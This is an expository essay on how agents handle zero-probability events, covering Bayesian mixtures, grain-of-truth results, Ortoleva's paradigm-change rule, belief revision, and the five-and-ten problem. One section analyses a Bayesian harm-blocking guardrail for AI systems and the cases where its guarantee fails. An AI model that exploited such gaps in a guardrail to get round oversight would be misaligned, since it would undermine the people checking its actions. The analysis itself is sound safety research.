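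This dispute matters little to an agent that wants to learn from finite data. The probability of all heads, like that of the two-tailed coin earlier, stays infinitesimal after any finite run of tosses, so the agent needs to give its hypotheses positive real weights instead.

### Smoothing and mixtures

Engineers avoid zeros in a simpler way. Suppose a forecaster has recorded ten days of weather without snow. If it uses the observed shares as probabilities, it gives zero to snow and to any month with even one snowy day. Add-one smoothing, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, prevents this by adding 1 to every count before dividing. With K categories and n observations, a category with count c gets probability (c + 1)/(n + K).

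| Weather | Days seen | Observed share | Add-one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 6 | 0.60 | 7/14 = 0.50 |
| Cloud | 3 | 0.30 | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 |
| Rain | 1 | 0.10 | 2/14 ≈ 0.14 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 1/14 ≈ 0.07 |

The estimate for snow falls as snowless days accumulate, to 1/100 after 96 of them, but never reaches zero. It also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. If the table had separate rows for light and heavy snow, each would get 1/15, and the total probability of snow would rise from 1/14 to 2/15. Hail isn't in the table, so smoothing gives it no probability.

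A mixture applies the same idea to whole models. Take a countable list of models ν₁, ν₂ and so on, each of which gives a probability to every finite sequence of observations, with positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. The mixture gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

Every term in the sum is at least zero, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for every model i. If any model on the list gives x a positive probability, the mixture does too.

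The same inequality limits how much worse the mixture can predict than the best model on its list. If a predictor's loss on x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x, then taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds model i's by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits, however long the sequence is. For a model with a weight of one in a million, the excess is at most about 20 bits. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use a bound of this kind together with a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The theorem implies that if the true process has positive weight, the mixture's predictions about the whole future converge to the true ones with probability 1.

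The widest mixture in common use is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. It includes every process whose probabilities a computer program can approach from below, and weights each one by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. The prior gives every finite sequence positive probability, because some program prints it. No program can compute the mixture exactly.

An agent can sometimes predict well without giving the exact truth positive weight, because nearby hypotheses can predict almost as well. For example, add-one smoothing with two categories is a mixture over coins of every possible bias, with a uniform prior that gives each exact bias probability zero. Yet it gives a particular sequence of n tosses with k heads the probability 1/((n + 1) × C(n, k)), where C(n, k) is the number of sequences with k heads. No coin gives such a sequence a probability above 1/C(n,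 k), because all C(n, k) of them are equally likely and their total can't exceed 1. The mixture's excess loss over any coin, including the true one, is therefore at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand tosses. This bound grows with n, unlike the bound for a coin with positive weight, but the average excess per toss still shrinks to zero.

### Agents that model one another

A mixture over all computable processes includes the true one if the world is computable. The world may not be computable if it contains another agent of the same kind. For example, AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, plans optimally using a universal mixture of environments. AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute to be part of that mixture, so an AIXI agent facing another AIXI agent gives probability zero to its true environment.

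Game theorists had met this problem earlier. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves, and best-respond to their beliefs about each other's strategies. They proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's prior contains a grain of truth. In its simplest form, this means the prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The proof needs only a weaker condition, absolute continuity, which requires that any event a player's beliefs give probability zero also has probability zero under the strategies in use.

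But these strategies depend on the priors. Suppose player 2's best response is missing from the strategies player 1 considers. Player 1 can add it, but this changes player 1's beliefs and therefore its own best response, which may now be missing from the strategies player 2 considers. If player 2 adds that one, its best response may change again. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the players need a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs over the class.

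Small classes of this kind exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives Kalai and Lehrer's example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round, or for ever, and defects permanently once either player has defected. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, its best response is also in the class.

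Larger classes run into a result by John Nachbar. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player that learns to predict a deterministic opponent will eventually win almost every round, and both players can't do that at once. For games like this, Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet four conditions together:

1. Each player learns to predict the other.
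2. The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
3. For every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability.
4. Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

Wyeth and colleagues give up the third condition by using reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A typical question is whether a program, given a certain input, outputs "heads" with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability equals p.

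That freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output "heads", then outputs "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs "heads" with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

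Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of strategies that a program can carry out with access to one such oracle. They prove that this class contains every computable strategy, a mixture that gives positive weight to every member, and a best response to that mixture. The class therefore solves Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and in any computable repeated game whose rules the players know, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

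If the players don't know the game, best-responding to their beliefs may not be enough, because they may wrongly think the actions that would correct those beliefs are too dangerous to try. The paper therefore uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a model at random from its posterior, follows the best plan for that model for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response then tends to 1.

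These results show what is possible in principle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer but can't compute how close they are. The players must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

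Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to embedded agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent's hypotheses are whole "universes" that include the agent itself. These hypotheses need a grain of truth about the universe and a "grain of uncertainty", which is positive probability for every finite history of actions and observations. Without the grain of uncertainty, the agent's predictions would be undefined after any action it was sure it wouldn't take.

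The paper constructs two classes that contain every computable universe as well as universes inhabited by these agents. One uses reflective oracles and allows agents with different priors that plan over an infinite horizon. But when a program might run forever without answering, the oracle can assign the missing probability to any output, so the mixture contains arbitrary elements. The other, the reflective universal inductor, is a mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. It leaves the missing probability out, but all the agents must share one prior, and a limit on queries restricts them to approximate planning over finite horizons.

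Under either construction, the agents learn to predict one another. They converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents that use the inductor plan further ahead and more accurately over time. Each agent then nearly best-responds to its own beliefs, and its observations don't contradict them. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, because an agent may treat its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, such an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

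### A safety guarantee that depends on the prior

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the risk of harm is too high. Because the true theory of the world is unknown, the guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data. All the paper's bounds assume that the true theory is on a countable list and has positive prior weight.

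When observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates on the true theory. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm gives a risk estimate at least as high as the true theory's. The paper doesn't specify how much data is enough.

For other kinds of data, the guarantee holds because unlucky data are unlikely to lower the true theory's posterior weight very far. Let p be the theory's prior weight. If the data come from that theory, the reciprocal of its posterior weight doesn't rise on average. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never drops below δp.

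The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is smaller than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept, so the highest risk predicted by any kept theory is at least the true risk. If p is zero, no positive α is smaller than δp, so the guarantee no longer applies.

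A tiny p preserves the guarantee but lets very unlikely theories block actions. With p at one in a million and δ at 1 per cent, α has to be below one in a hundred million. A theory with a posterior weight of one in ten million then stays on the list and can block any action that would be harmful if the theory were true. Choosing α is also a problem when the list is infinite, because the weights get arbitrarily close to zero and no α fixed in advance is small enough for every theory that might be true.

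The paper's experiment avoids this problem by using a finite list. An agent chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, and an unusually high reward sets off an explosion that ends the episode. The 1,024 possible strings are equally likely at the start, so p is 1/1,024. For δ = 5 per cent, α would have to be below about 0.00005.

Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the predicted risk over all the theories. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had an even chance of causing an explosion. The theorem therefore applies in the range of α where the guardrail let the agent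 do very little.

### How much does a minute prior help?

When several hypotheses allow the data, a small prior weight on the true one delays the agent in coming to favor it. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If each observation favors the true hypothesis over its rival by b bits on average, it takes about log₂(1/w)/b observations to overcome a prior weight of w. The table shows roughly how many tosses it takes for the hypothesis with the coin's true bias to overtake the hypothesis that the coin is fair, which started with nearly all the weight.

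| True coin | Bits gained per toss | Prior of one in a million | Prior of 2^(−1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lands tails | 1 | 20 tosses | 1,000 tosses |
| Lands tails 60% of the time | 0.029 | 690 tosses | 34,000 tosses |

The weight in the last column is plausible, because the universal prior gives it to a theory whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. If two theories make the same predictions about everything the agent can observe, no amount of data changes the odds between them. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a signal shows that harm has occurred under one theory, but only that a device has recorded harm under the other. Both theories predict the same data while the device works.

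The delay matters most when the agent must not be wrong even once. Before seeing any evidence, an agent that gives a danger a probability of one in a million will ignore it unless the danger would do about a million times as much harm as taking precautions would.

However, a hypothesis with a tiny prior can become probable after a single observation if that observation rules out every hypothesis with a larger prior. Suppose an agent is almost sure that a coin has two heads, but gives a fair coin a probability of nine in ten million and a two-tailed coin one in ten million. A single tail rules out the two-headed coin, so only the ratio of the two small priors matters, not their size. The probability that the coin is fair becomes 0.82, the same as for the agent with a ranked list.

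The result changes if the agent also allows for a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading each toss, independently of the others. A single tail is then far more likely to be a misreading than a real tail from a different coin. After two tails, the agent still gives the two-headed coin a probability of about 75 per cent, but after three, that probability falls below 1 per cent.

Including a catch-all hypothesis also keeps every probability positive. Meulemans and colleagues note that the hypothesis of a universe where everything happens uniformly at random is enough to supply the grain of uncertainty. But if this is the only hypothesis that allows what the agent has just seen, the agent will consider every continuation equally likely.

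## How should an agent choose a new model when its old one is refuted?

An agent that averages over many models rarely has to replace any of them, but many agents work with one model at a time and must pick another when an observation refutes the current one. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) proposes a rule for this choice, called the hypothesis-testing model.

### Testing one model at a time

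1. The agent has a list of models, each a probability distribution over the same possibilities, and gives each model a weight. It works only with the model that has the highest weight.
2. It has a threshold ε, which is at least 0 and less than 1. When it learns that an event occurred, it looks up the probability its working model gave to that event.
3. If that probability is above ε, the agent keeps the model and applies Bayes' rule.
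4. Otherwise it multiplies every model's weight by the probability that model gave to the event, and switches to the model with the highest product.
5. It conditions the chosen model on the event.

If ε is 0, the agent reconsiders its model only after an event it gave probability zero. Ortoleva requires that at least one model on the list gives each event positive probability, and that two models never tie for the highest product. Without the ban on ties, any pattern of beliefs would fit the theory.

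For example, a technician has three models of a pump. A sound pump never stops, a worn one stops on 10 per cent of days, and a failing one stops on 60 per cent. One day the pump stops.

| Model | Weight | Probability of a stop | Product | Share when averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Worn | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 45% |
| Failing | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 55% |

Ortoleva's rule selects the failing-pump model, so the technician now expects a stop tomorrow with probability 0.6. A technician who averages over the models expects one with probability 0.37. The observed stop wasn't a null event for this technician, because the three models together gave it a probability of 0.055.

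### What the agent gains and loses by not averaging

Ortoleva's rule discards a model that scored almost as well as the one it selects. If the failing pump had started with a weight of 0.04, the rule would have selected the worn pump. The result also depends on how finely the technician divides the models. Suppose the technician splits the failing pump into two kinds that make the same predictions, each with a weight of 0.025. Each kind then scores 0.015, so the rule selects the worn pump, even though the technician's information about pumps is the same. Averaging gives the same answer with or without the split.

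The technician's beliefs can also jump. In Ortoleva's definition, beliefs depend on everything the agent has learned, and the test always applies to the agent's original model. If the pump runs normally the next day, the product for the worn pump is 0.025 × 0.9 = 0.0225 and the product for the failing pump is 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012. The technician switches to the worn pump, and the expected chance of another stop drops from 0.6 to 0.1. If the technician averaged instead, it would drop from 0.37 to 0.27.

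Ortoleva gives several reasons why an agent might still use one model. Working out the predictions of every model takes a lot of effort, people tend to neglect unlikely possibilities, and they may prefer simple theories. Ortoleva also cites work by Itzhak Gilboa and Larry Samuelson showing that agents can overfit their data and predict worse when they consider complex theories.

A positive threshold also lets an agent drop a model that made the evidence unlikely but not impossible. An agent with a ranked list of models that starts with a fair coin never drops that model, however many tails it sees. Now suppose an agent gives the fair coin a weight of 0.999 and a two-tailed coin a weight of 0.001, with a threshold of ε = 0.001. Ten tails in a row have probability 1/1,024 under the fair coin, which is just below the threshold. The two-tailed coin then has the higher product of weight and probability,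 so the agent switches to it. But the agent is now certain that the coin has two tails, while averaging over the two models would make this only 51 per cent likely.

This agent is also open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Before the first toss, it will pay 1/2,048 of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 if ten tails are followed by a head. If a head comes up in the first ten tosses, the ticket is worthless. If ten tails come up, the agent is sure the next toss will be a tail, so it gives the ticket back for nothing. Either way it loses what it paid, which is only about a twentieth of a cent. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves more generally that an agent that almost always follows Bayes' rule is exposed only to small Dutch books.

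The Bayesian alternative is less attractive if all the agent's models are wrong. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some non-Bayesian rules can do better than Bayes' rule in that case. This weakens the case for treating every departure from Bayes' rule as an error, but it doesn't favor Ortoleva's rule over other non-Bayesian rules.

Ortoleva's own justification for the hypothesis-testing model is a theorem about consistency. Suppose someone has lost a key. If told it is in the kitchen or the hall, they are sure it is in the hall; if told the hall or the garage, they are sure it is in the garage; and if told the garage or the kitchen, they are sure it is in the kitchen. Ortoleva's dynamic coherence axiom forbids such circles. Ortoleva proves that an agent fits the model exactly when it satisfies this axiom, maximises expected utility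 before and after learning, and believes what it is told. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so the technician can't use it to judge whether 0.05 was a sensible weight for a failing pump.

### A fixed order of surprises

An agent with ordered surprises keeps a ranked list of distributions, of the kind that matches a conditional probability system, and adopts the first one that allows the event. A technician who ranked the pump models by weight would switch from the sound-pump model to the worn-pump model, even if a worn pump stopped only once in a million days.

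Dominiak and colleagues prove that every agent of this kind fits Ortoleva's model with ε = 0. In the proof, they choose weights that fall so steeply that the agent selects a later distribution only when all the earlier ones gave the observed event probability zero.

They use a more detailed version of the coin example to show that the converse is false. The agent's main distribution covers heads and tails. A second covers landings on the edge, with probability 7/8 for the thick part and 1/8 for a part that has worn thin. A third covers two marked spots on the floor, with probability 1/2 each. The three distributions have weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

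If the agent learns that the coin landed on neither face, the edge distribution scores 1/3 and the spots 1/6. The agent therefore adopts the edge distribution, which makes it sure that the coin is on its edge and gives the thin part a probability of 1/8. If it then learns that the coin isn't on the thick part, Bayes' rule would make it certain of the thin part. But the edge distribution now scores 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24, so Ortoleva's agent switches to the spots. With weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the edge distribution would still have scored highest, and the agent would have behaved like one with a fixed order.

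Once Ortoleva's agent has been surprised, it can abandon its new model for a rival without observing anything the new model ruled out. The coin agent did this, and so did the technician who switched from the failing pump to the worn one. Trying models in a fixed order prevents such switches, so an agent can plan for what it would believe at each later stage. But the agent then ignores how well a later model explains the surprise unless all the earlier ones have been ruled out. Neither rule is better in general. A fixed order suits an agent that needs consistent contingency plans, while Ortoleva's rule suits one that has several serious rivals to its first model.

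### The closest admissible belief

Another natural idea is that an agent should change its beliefs as little as the evidence allows. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, turn this into a rule. The agent has a measure of how far each distribution is from its current one. When it learns that an event has occurred, it adopts the closest distribution that gives that event probability 1.

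For events with positive probability, choosing the new distribution closest to the old one gives exactly Bayes' rule under a large family of distance measures. The family includes versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Other measures give different results. Suppose three states have probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the agent learns that the first is false. Bayes' rule raises the other two probabilities to 0.875 and 0.125. Minimizing straight-line distance adds 0.30 to each, which gives 0.65 and 0.35.

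The distance measures that yield Bayes' rule don't single out a new distribution after a null event. They compare each state's new probability with its old one and weight the comparison by the old probability. Every state inside the null event has weight zero, and every state outside it now has probability zero, so all the candidate distributions are equally far from the old one. Minimizing straight-line distance does single one out, by spreading probability evenly over the event. For the coin that landed on neither face, this gives "edge" and "lost" 1/2 each, whatever the agent knows about coins. To get 3/4 and 1/4 instead, the agent has to build those numbers into the distance measure.

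Dominiak and colleagues also prove that inertial updating, where the agent changes its beliefs as little as possible, allows exactly the same behaviour as Ortoleva's approach, where the agent tests its model and replaces it if it fails. Their proof treats each event as a budget and the agent's new belief as the item it buys. Dynamic coherence then corresponds to the consistency condition that lets economists describe a shopper as maximising something.

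*Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025) extends the idea to vaguer information, such as a report that 80 per cent of similar patients improved. It represents the report as a set of distributions, and the agent again adopts the one closest to its prior. Two agents with the same prior and the same report can end up with different beliefs, even if the distances they use both agree with Bayes' rule. These disagreements arise even without null events, since the paper assumes that the prior gives every state positive probability. The paper also cites an experiment by Kovach, Daniel Martin and Tserenjigmid in which people received recommendations from an AI system. Participants kept their beliefs when the recommendation fitted them and changed them substantially when it didn't. This supports inertia as a description of how people update, but doesn't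 show that agents should update this way.

### Belief revision in logic

Logicians have studied minimal change without probabilities. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM postulates for an agent that accepts some sentences and not others. When the agent learns a consistent sentence A, it must accept A and remain consistent. If A is consistent with what it already accepts, it must keep all its old beliefs and add A. If B is compatible with what the agent accepts after learning A, then learning "A and B" must have the same result as learning A and then adding B.

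Adam Grove proved in 1988 that an agent obeys the postulates exactly when it acts as if it ranked all possibilities by plausibility and, on learning A, accepted whatever is true in all the most plausible cases where A holds. If "accepting" a sentence means giving it probability 1, an agent with ordered surprises meets this condition, because the order of its distributions supplies the ranking, but Ortoleva's coin agent doesn't. After learning "neither face", the coin agent considers the thin edge possible, so adding "not the thick edge" to that news should make it accept the thin edge, but it accepts the spots instead. An agent with a positive threshold also breaks the rule about keeping old beliefs, because it can drop a model that the news doesn't contradict.

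The postulates don't specify which ranking to use. Suppose two colleagues each look into a different box and report that the coin inside shows tails. The agent believes both, then opens one box and finds heads. It should go on believing the other report if the two were independent, but probably not if both colleagues were playing the same joke. Robert Stalnaker has argued that many supposed counterexamples to AGM depend on unstated information of this kind about the sources.

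AGM also doesn't give the agent a new ranking to use for the next surprise. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, from 1988, provides one. It gives each possibility a rank, which is a whole-number degree of disbelief, with 0 for those the agent doesn't disbelieve at all. An event's rank is the lowest rank of any possibility in it. Suppose heads and tails have rank 0, "edge" rank 1 and "lost" rank 2, and a friend reports that the coin landed on neither face. The agent lowers the ranks of the possibilities that fit the report equally until the lowest is 0, so "edge" gets 0 and "lost" gets 1. It raises heads and tails to a rank that reflects its trust in the friend, say 3.

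The agent now disbelieves heads but hasn't ruled it out, so it can return to heads if a photograph shows that the friend was wrong. Ordinary conditioning would have given heads probability zero. Ranks behave like powers of ε, where ε is now an infinitesimal, so rank 2 corresponds to a probability of about ε². Ranks leave out finite ratios, so an agent that puts both parts of the edge at rank 1 can't also hold that one is seven times as likely as the other.

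### Evidence that was never in the space

All these rules need some model that allows what happened, so they can't help an agent that never thought of a coin landing on its edge. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, describes a way to distinguish this agent from one that gives "edge" probability zero. An agent that gives an event probability zero will bet everything against it, while an agent that has never thought of the event acts as if both the event and its opposite were irrelevant.

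Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that discovering a new possibility should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged, a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. An agent that considered heads and tails equally likely before seeing the coin land on its edge should still consider them equally likely on the next toss. The rule doesn't determine the probability of edge, so the agent could give heads, tails and edge 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, or 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice.

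Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that reverse Bayesianism holds in general. They distinguish discovering a new possibility from noticing a distinction within the old ones. In an example of the second kind, a filmgoer thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be German as French, then realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is. The rule keeps the ratio at two to one. But if the filmgoer already knew that the cinema avoids films with difficult language, and now sees that most German films would be too difficult, the ratio should change. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no clear line separates the beliefs that growing awareness affects from the rest.

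A defender of reverse Bayesianism can answer that the filmgoer has done two things, noticing a distinction and then drawing on knowledge about the cinema. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, describes a similar process in which an agent first revises what it is aware of and only then extends its probabilities. A rule such as reverse Bayesianism can apply only to the second step. This reply saves the rule by limiting its scope. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) instead relaxed it by letting a discovery eliminate some of the old states.

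*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) proposes a rule, "extended Bayesianism", for agents who discover new possibilities and receive evidence at the same time. Suppose a patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests exclude C2. The patient had never considered C2, so he can't condition on its absence directly. Under the rule, he first divides C's probability between the two variants and then conditions. An even split gives A, B and C1 probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Other splits give A a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, but A is always twice as likely as B, because the evidence excludes no part of either.

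The constraint disappears if the evidence could be either true or false under each of the old possibilities. Suppose the doctor instead reports a blood marker that the patient had never heard of. The marker might be present in any share of each disease's cases, so the patient can adopt almost any new probabilities, as long as diseases that had probability zero keep it. Piermont regards this as the right result for a paradigm shift. The old beliefs don't imply anything more specific, so the patient still has to find out how common the marker is in each disease. If the prior gave probability zero to everything compatible with the evidence, extended Bayesianism, like Bayes' rule, imposes no constraint at all.

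Halpern and Piermont (2020) also point out in *Dynamic Awareness* that a disclosure can make an agent aware of something and, at the same time, give it evidence about that thing. For example, a patient who first hears of a disease from his doctor has some reason to think he might have it.

Schipper combines reverse Bayesianism with Ortoleva's rule and finds that an agent can abandon a model it was 99 per cent sure of without learning whether anything is true. In the example, the agent gives weight 0.99 to a model in which p is as likely as not, and 0.01 to one in which p is twice as likely as its negation. It then becomes aware of a new distinction. If the favoured model can be extended in 100 equally weighted ways, each extension gets 0.0099. If the other model has only one extension, that extension gets the full 0.01, so the agent adopts it. Schipper suggests that this might suit transformative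 ideas, which should make people doubt their old assumptions. But here the switch comes only from counting extensions, the same weakness that appeared when the technician split the failing pump in two. An agent that averaged over the models would give p a probability of about 0.502 both before and after.

People seem to follow reverse Bayesianism in simple cases. In experiments by Christoph Becker, Tigran Melkonyan and colleagues, participants didn't systematically depart from it when the new situation still contained elements of the old one.

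### The detective-story experiment

Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, tested whether people can come to believe something they had ruled out. They gave students a story of about 620 words in which a woman's jewellery disappears. The story included a burglar and made the woman's son and husband look innocent. The students divided 100 points among nine characters and "others" according to how likely each was to have taken the jewellery.

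In the first experiment, 76 per cent of the 57 students gave the son exactly zero probability of being the thief, and nobody gave him more than 10 per cent. One group then learned that he had wrecked a friend's car and needed money for repairs. Their average probability that he was the thief was 34 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for all the students before the news. In the second experiment, with 58 students, the news was that the husband had secret gambling debts, and his average rose from 1.6 to 39 per cent. In 20 per cent of cases, participants went from zero to high confidence in a single step.

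The researchers concede that nobody can verify that a stated zero is exactly zero, so they also tested Bayes' rule in another way. Under the rule, if learning of the guilt doubles the probability of the motive, learning the motive must double the probability of guilt. A separate group judged the claim about the son 40 per cent likely, and 79 per cent likely once told that he was the thief. That is roughly a doubling, so learning the motive should have rahis probability of guilt from 1.5 to about 3 per cent. The difference between that and 34 per cent was highly significant, and remained so after the researchers excluded 23 students who had done badly on simple attention questions.

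Rounding very small probabilities down to zero can't by itself explain such a large jump. But the two factors came from different people, and the students were reading a mystery, where a sudden mention of a character's debts suggests that he did it. That hint is much stronger evidence than the debts themselves, and the students may have updated on it. Ortoleva's model doesn't easily explain the result either, because the students had found the motive fairly plausible, at 40 per cent. The motive would count as a surprise only if the model's threshold were at least that high.

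Basieva and colleagues prefer an explanation that uses the mathematics of quantum theory but not its physics. They represent a belief state as an arrow in a space with a separate direction for each suspect. New evidence projects the arrow onto a new direction, which can include a suspect who previously had probability zero. For example, evidence that points equally towards a current suspect and a new one gives each of them probability 1/2. But the researchers chose the projection to match the experiment, after seeing how the students' probabilities had changed. The model shows that a coherent formalism can describe a jump from zero, but it doesn't predict how far people will jump or show that the students were right to suspect the son.

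## How can an agent evaluate an action it is certain not to take?

An agent also needs beliefs about null events that never happen, because it has to compare an option with the alternatives before rejecting it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates each act by its expected utility conditional on that act, so if the driver is certain to take the bridge, the value of taking the tunnel is undefined.

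### Pruss's perfectly rational agent

In an example from Pruss (2026), *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, an agent will get $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can leave the coin fair or load it so that tails has probability 3/4. The fair coin is worth 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $1 = $3, and the loaded coin is worth 1/4 × $5 + 3/4 × $1 = $2.

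A perfectly rational agent therefore leaves the coin fair. If it knows that it is perfectly rational, it gives loading the coin probability zero, so its probability of heads given a loaded coin is undefined. It can then no longer make the comparison that led it to reject loading. Without that comparison, nothing guarantees that it will leave the coin fair, so loading has some probability after all, and the agent can make the comparison again.

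The natural reply is that the agent knows how loaded coins behave, so it doesn't need to calculate the 1/4 by dividing probabilities. A conditional probability system can contain that number from the start. Pruss considers this approach, along with a theory that treats the probabilities on the supposition of each act as basic, and worries that both complicate decision theory. The complication seems worth accepting for the coin, but accepting it helps less when the choice itself is evidence about what the agent will be paid.

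*More on wagers for the perfectly rational* (Pruss, 2026) describes such a case, in which the agent must choose one of two wagers on a fair coin.

| Wager | Wins on | Pays a perfectly rational agent | Pays anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Heads | $1 | $3 |
| Second | Tails | $2 | $1 |

An agent certain of its own perfect rationality should apparently take the second wager, which is worth $1 to it, over the first, which is worth 50 cents. If so, only an imperfect agent ever takes the first wager, so conditional on taking it, the agent is imperfect and can expect $1.50. A conditional probability system that fills in the missing number with this belief makes the first wager look better, which leads the agent to the wrong choice.

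Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by the expected utility of what it would cause. In Pruss's version, the agent weighs the hypotheses "I am perfectly rational" and "I am not" by their current probabilities, so it needs to know what the first wager would pay if it were perfectly rational and took the wager. If perfectly rational agents can't take the wager, that condition is a contradiction, and Pruss calls conditioning on a contradiction "simply nonsense".

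A reader of the post suggested giving red tokens to the perfectly rational agents beforehand, so that an agent with a token could ask what each wager would pay a token holder. Pruss replied that the problem returns if the agent is certain that all the perfectly rational agents, and only they, have tokens. The wagers show that no extension of conditional probability gives the intuitive answer in every case. But they resemble the Liar paradox because their payoffs depend on whether the choice was rational, and few real choices have payoffs like that.

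### The five-and-ten problem

The missing value can also lead an agent to keep making a bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Let p be the probability it gives to taking the $10. If p is positive, the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is p/p = 1. If p is zero, this ratio is undefined, and the agent can expect anything from taking the $10, including nothing. An agent that expects nothing takes the $5, as it was certain it would, so it never observes anything that contradicts its beliefs.

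Christiano (2018) acknowledges in *EDT vs CDT 2* that he left this difficulty out of an earlier defence of EDT. Reflective oracles let agents reason about programs like themselves, but Taylor (2018) notes in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* that they don't remove the difficulty if they can answer arbitrarily about events of probability zero. An agent can then take either the $5 or the $10 and, without contradiction, expect disaster from the other.

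The same thing can happen to an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that knows its own source code and searches for proofs about how much money it would get by taking each bill. If it proves that taking the $5 gets it more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

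1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's proof system can itself prove this.
5. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.

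So S is provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that the set-up is slightly rigged, because the program takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer program would search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one it finds about both bills. It would take the $10 in this simple case because the genuine proof is very short. But if the environment is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely does, and the program may find the spurious one first.

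Demski and Garrabrant use the banknote example because it shows that nobody has a full account of how an agent works out the consequences of actions it won't take, even when it knows everything else. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will have trouble choosing between banknotes, and people don't have that trouble either.

### Setting the action by intervention

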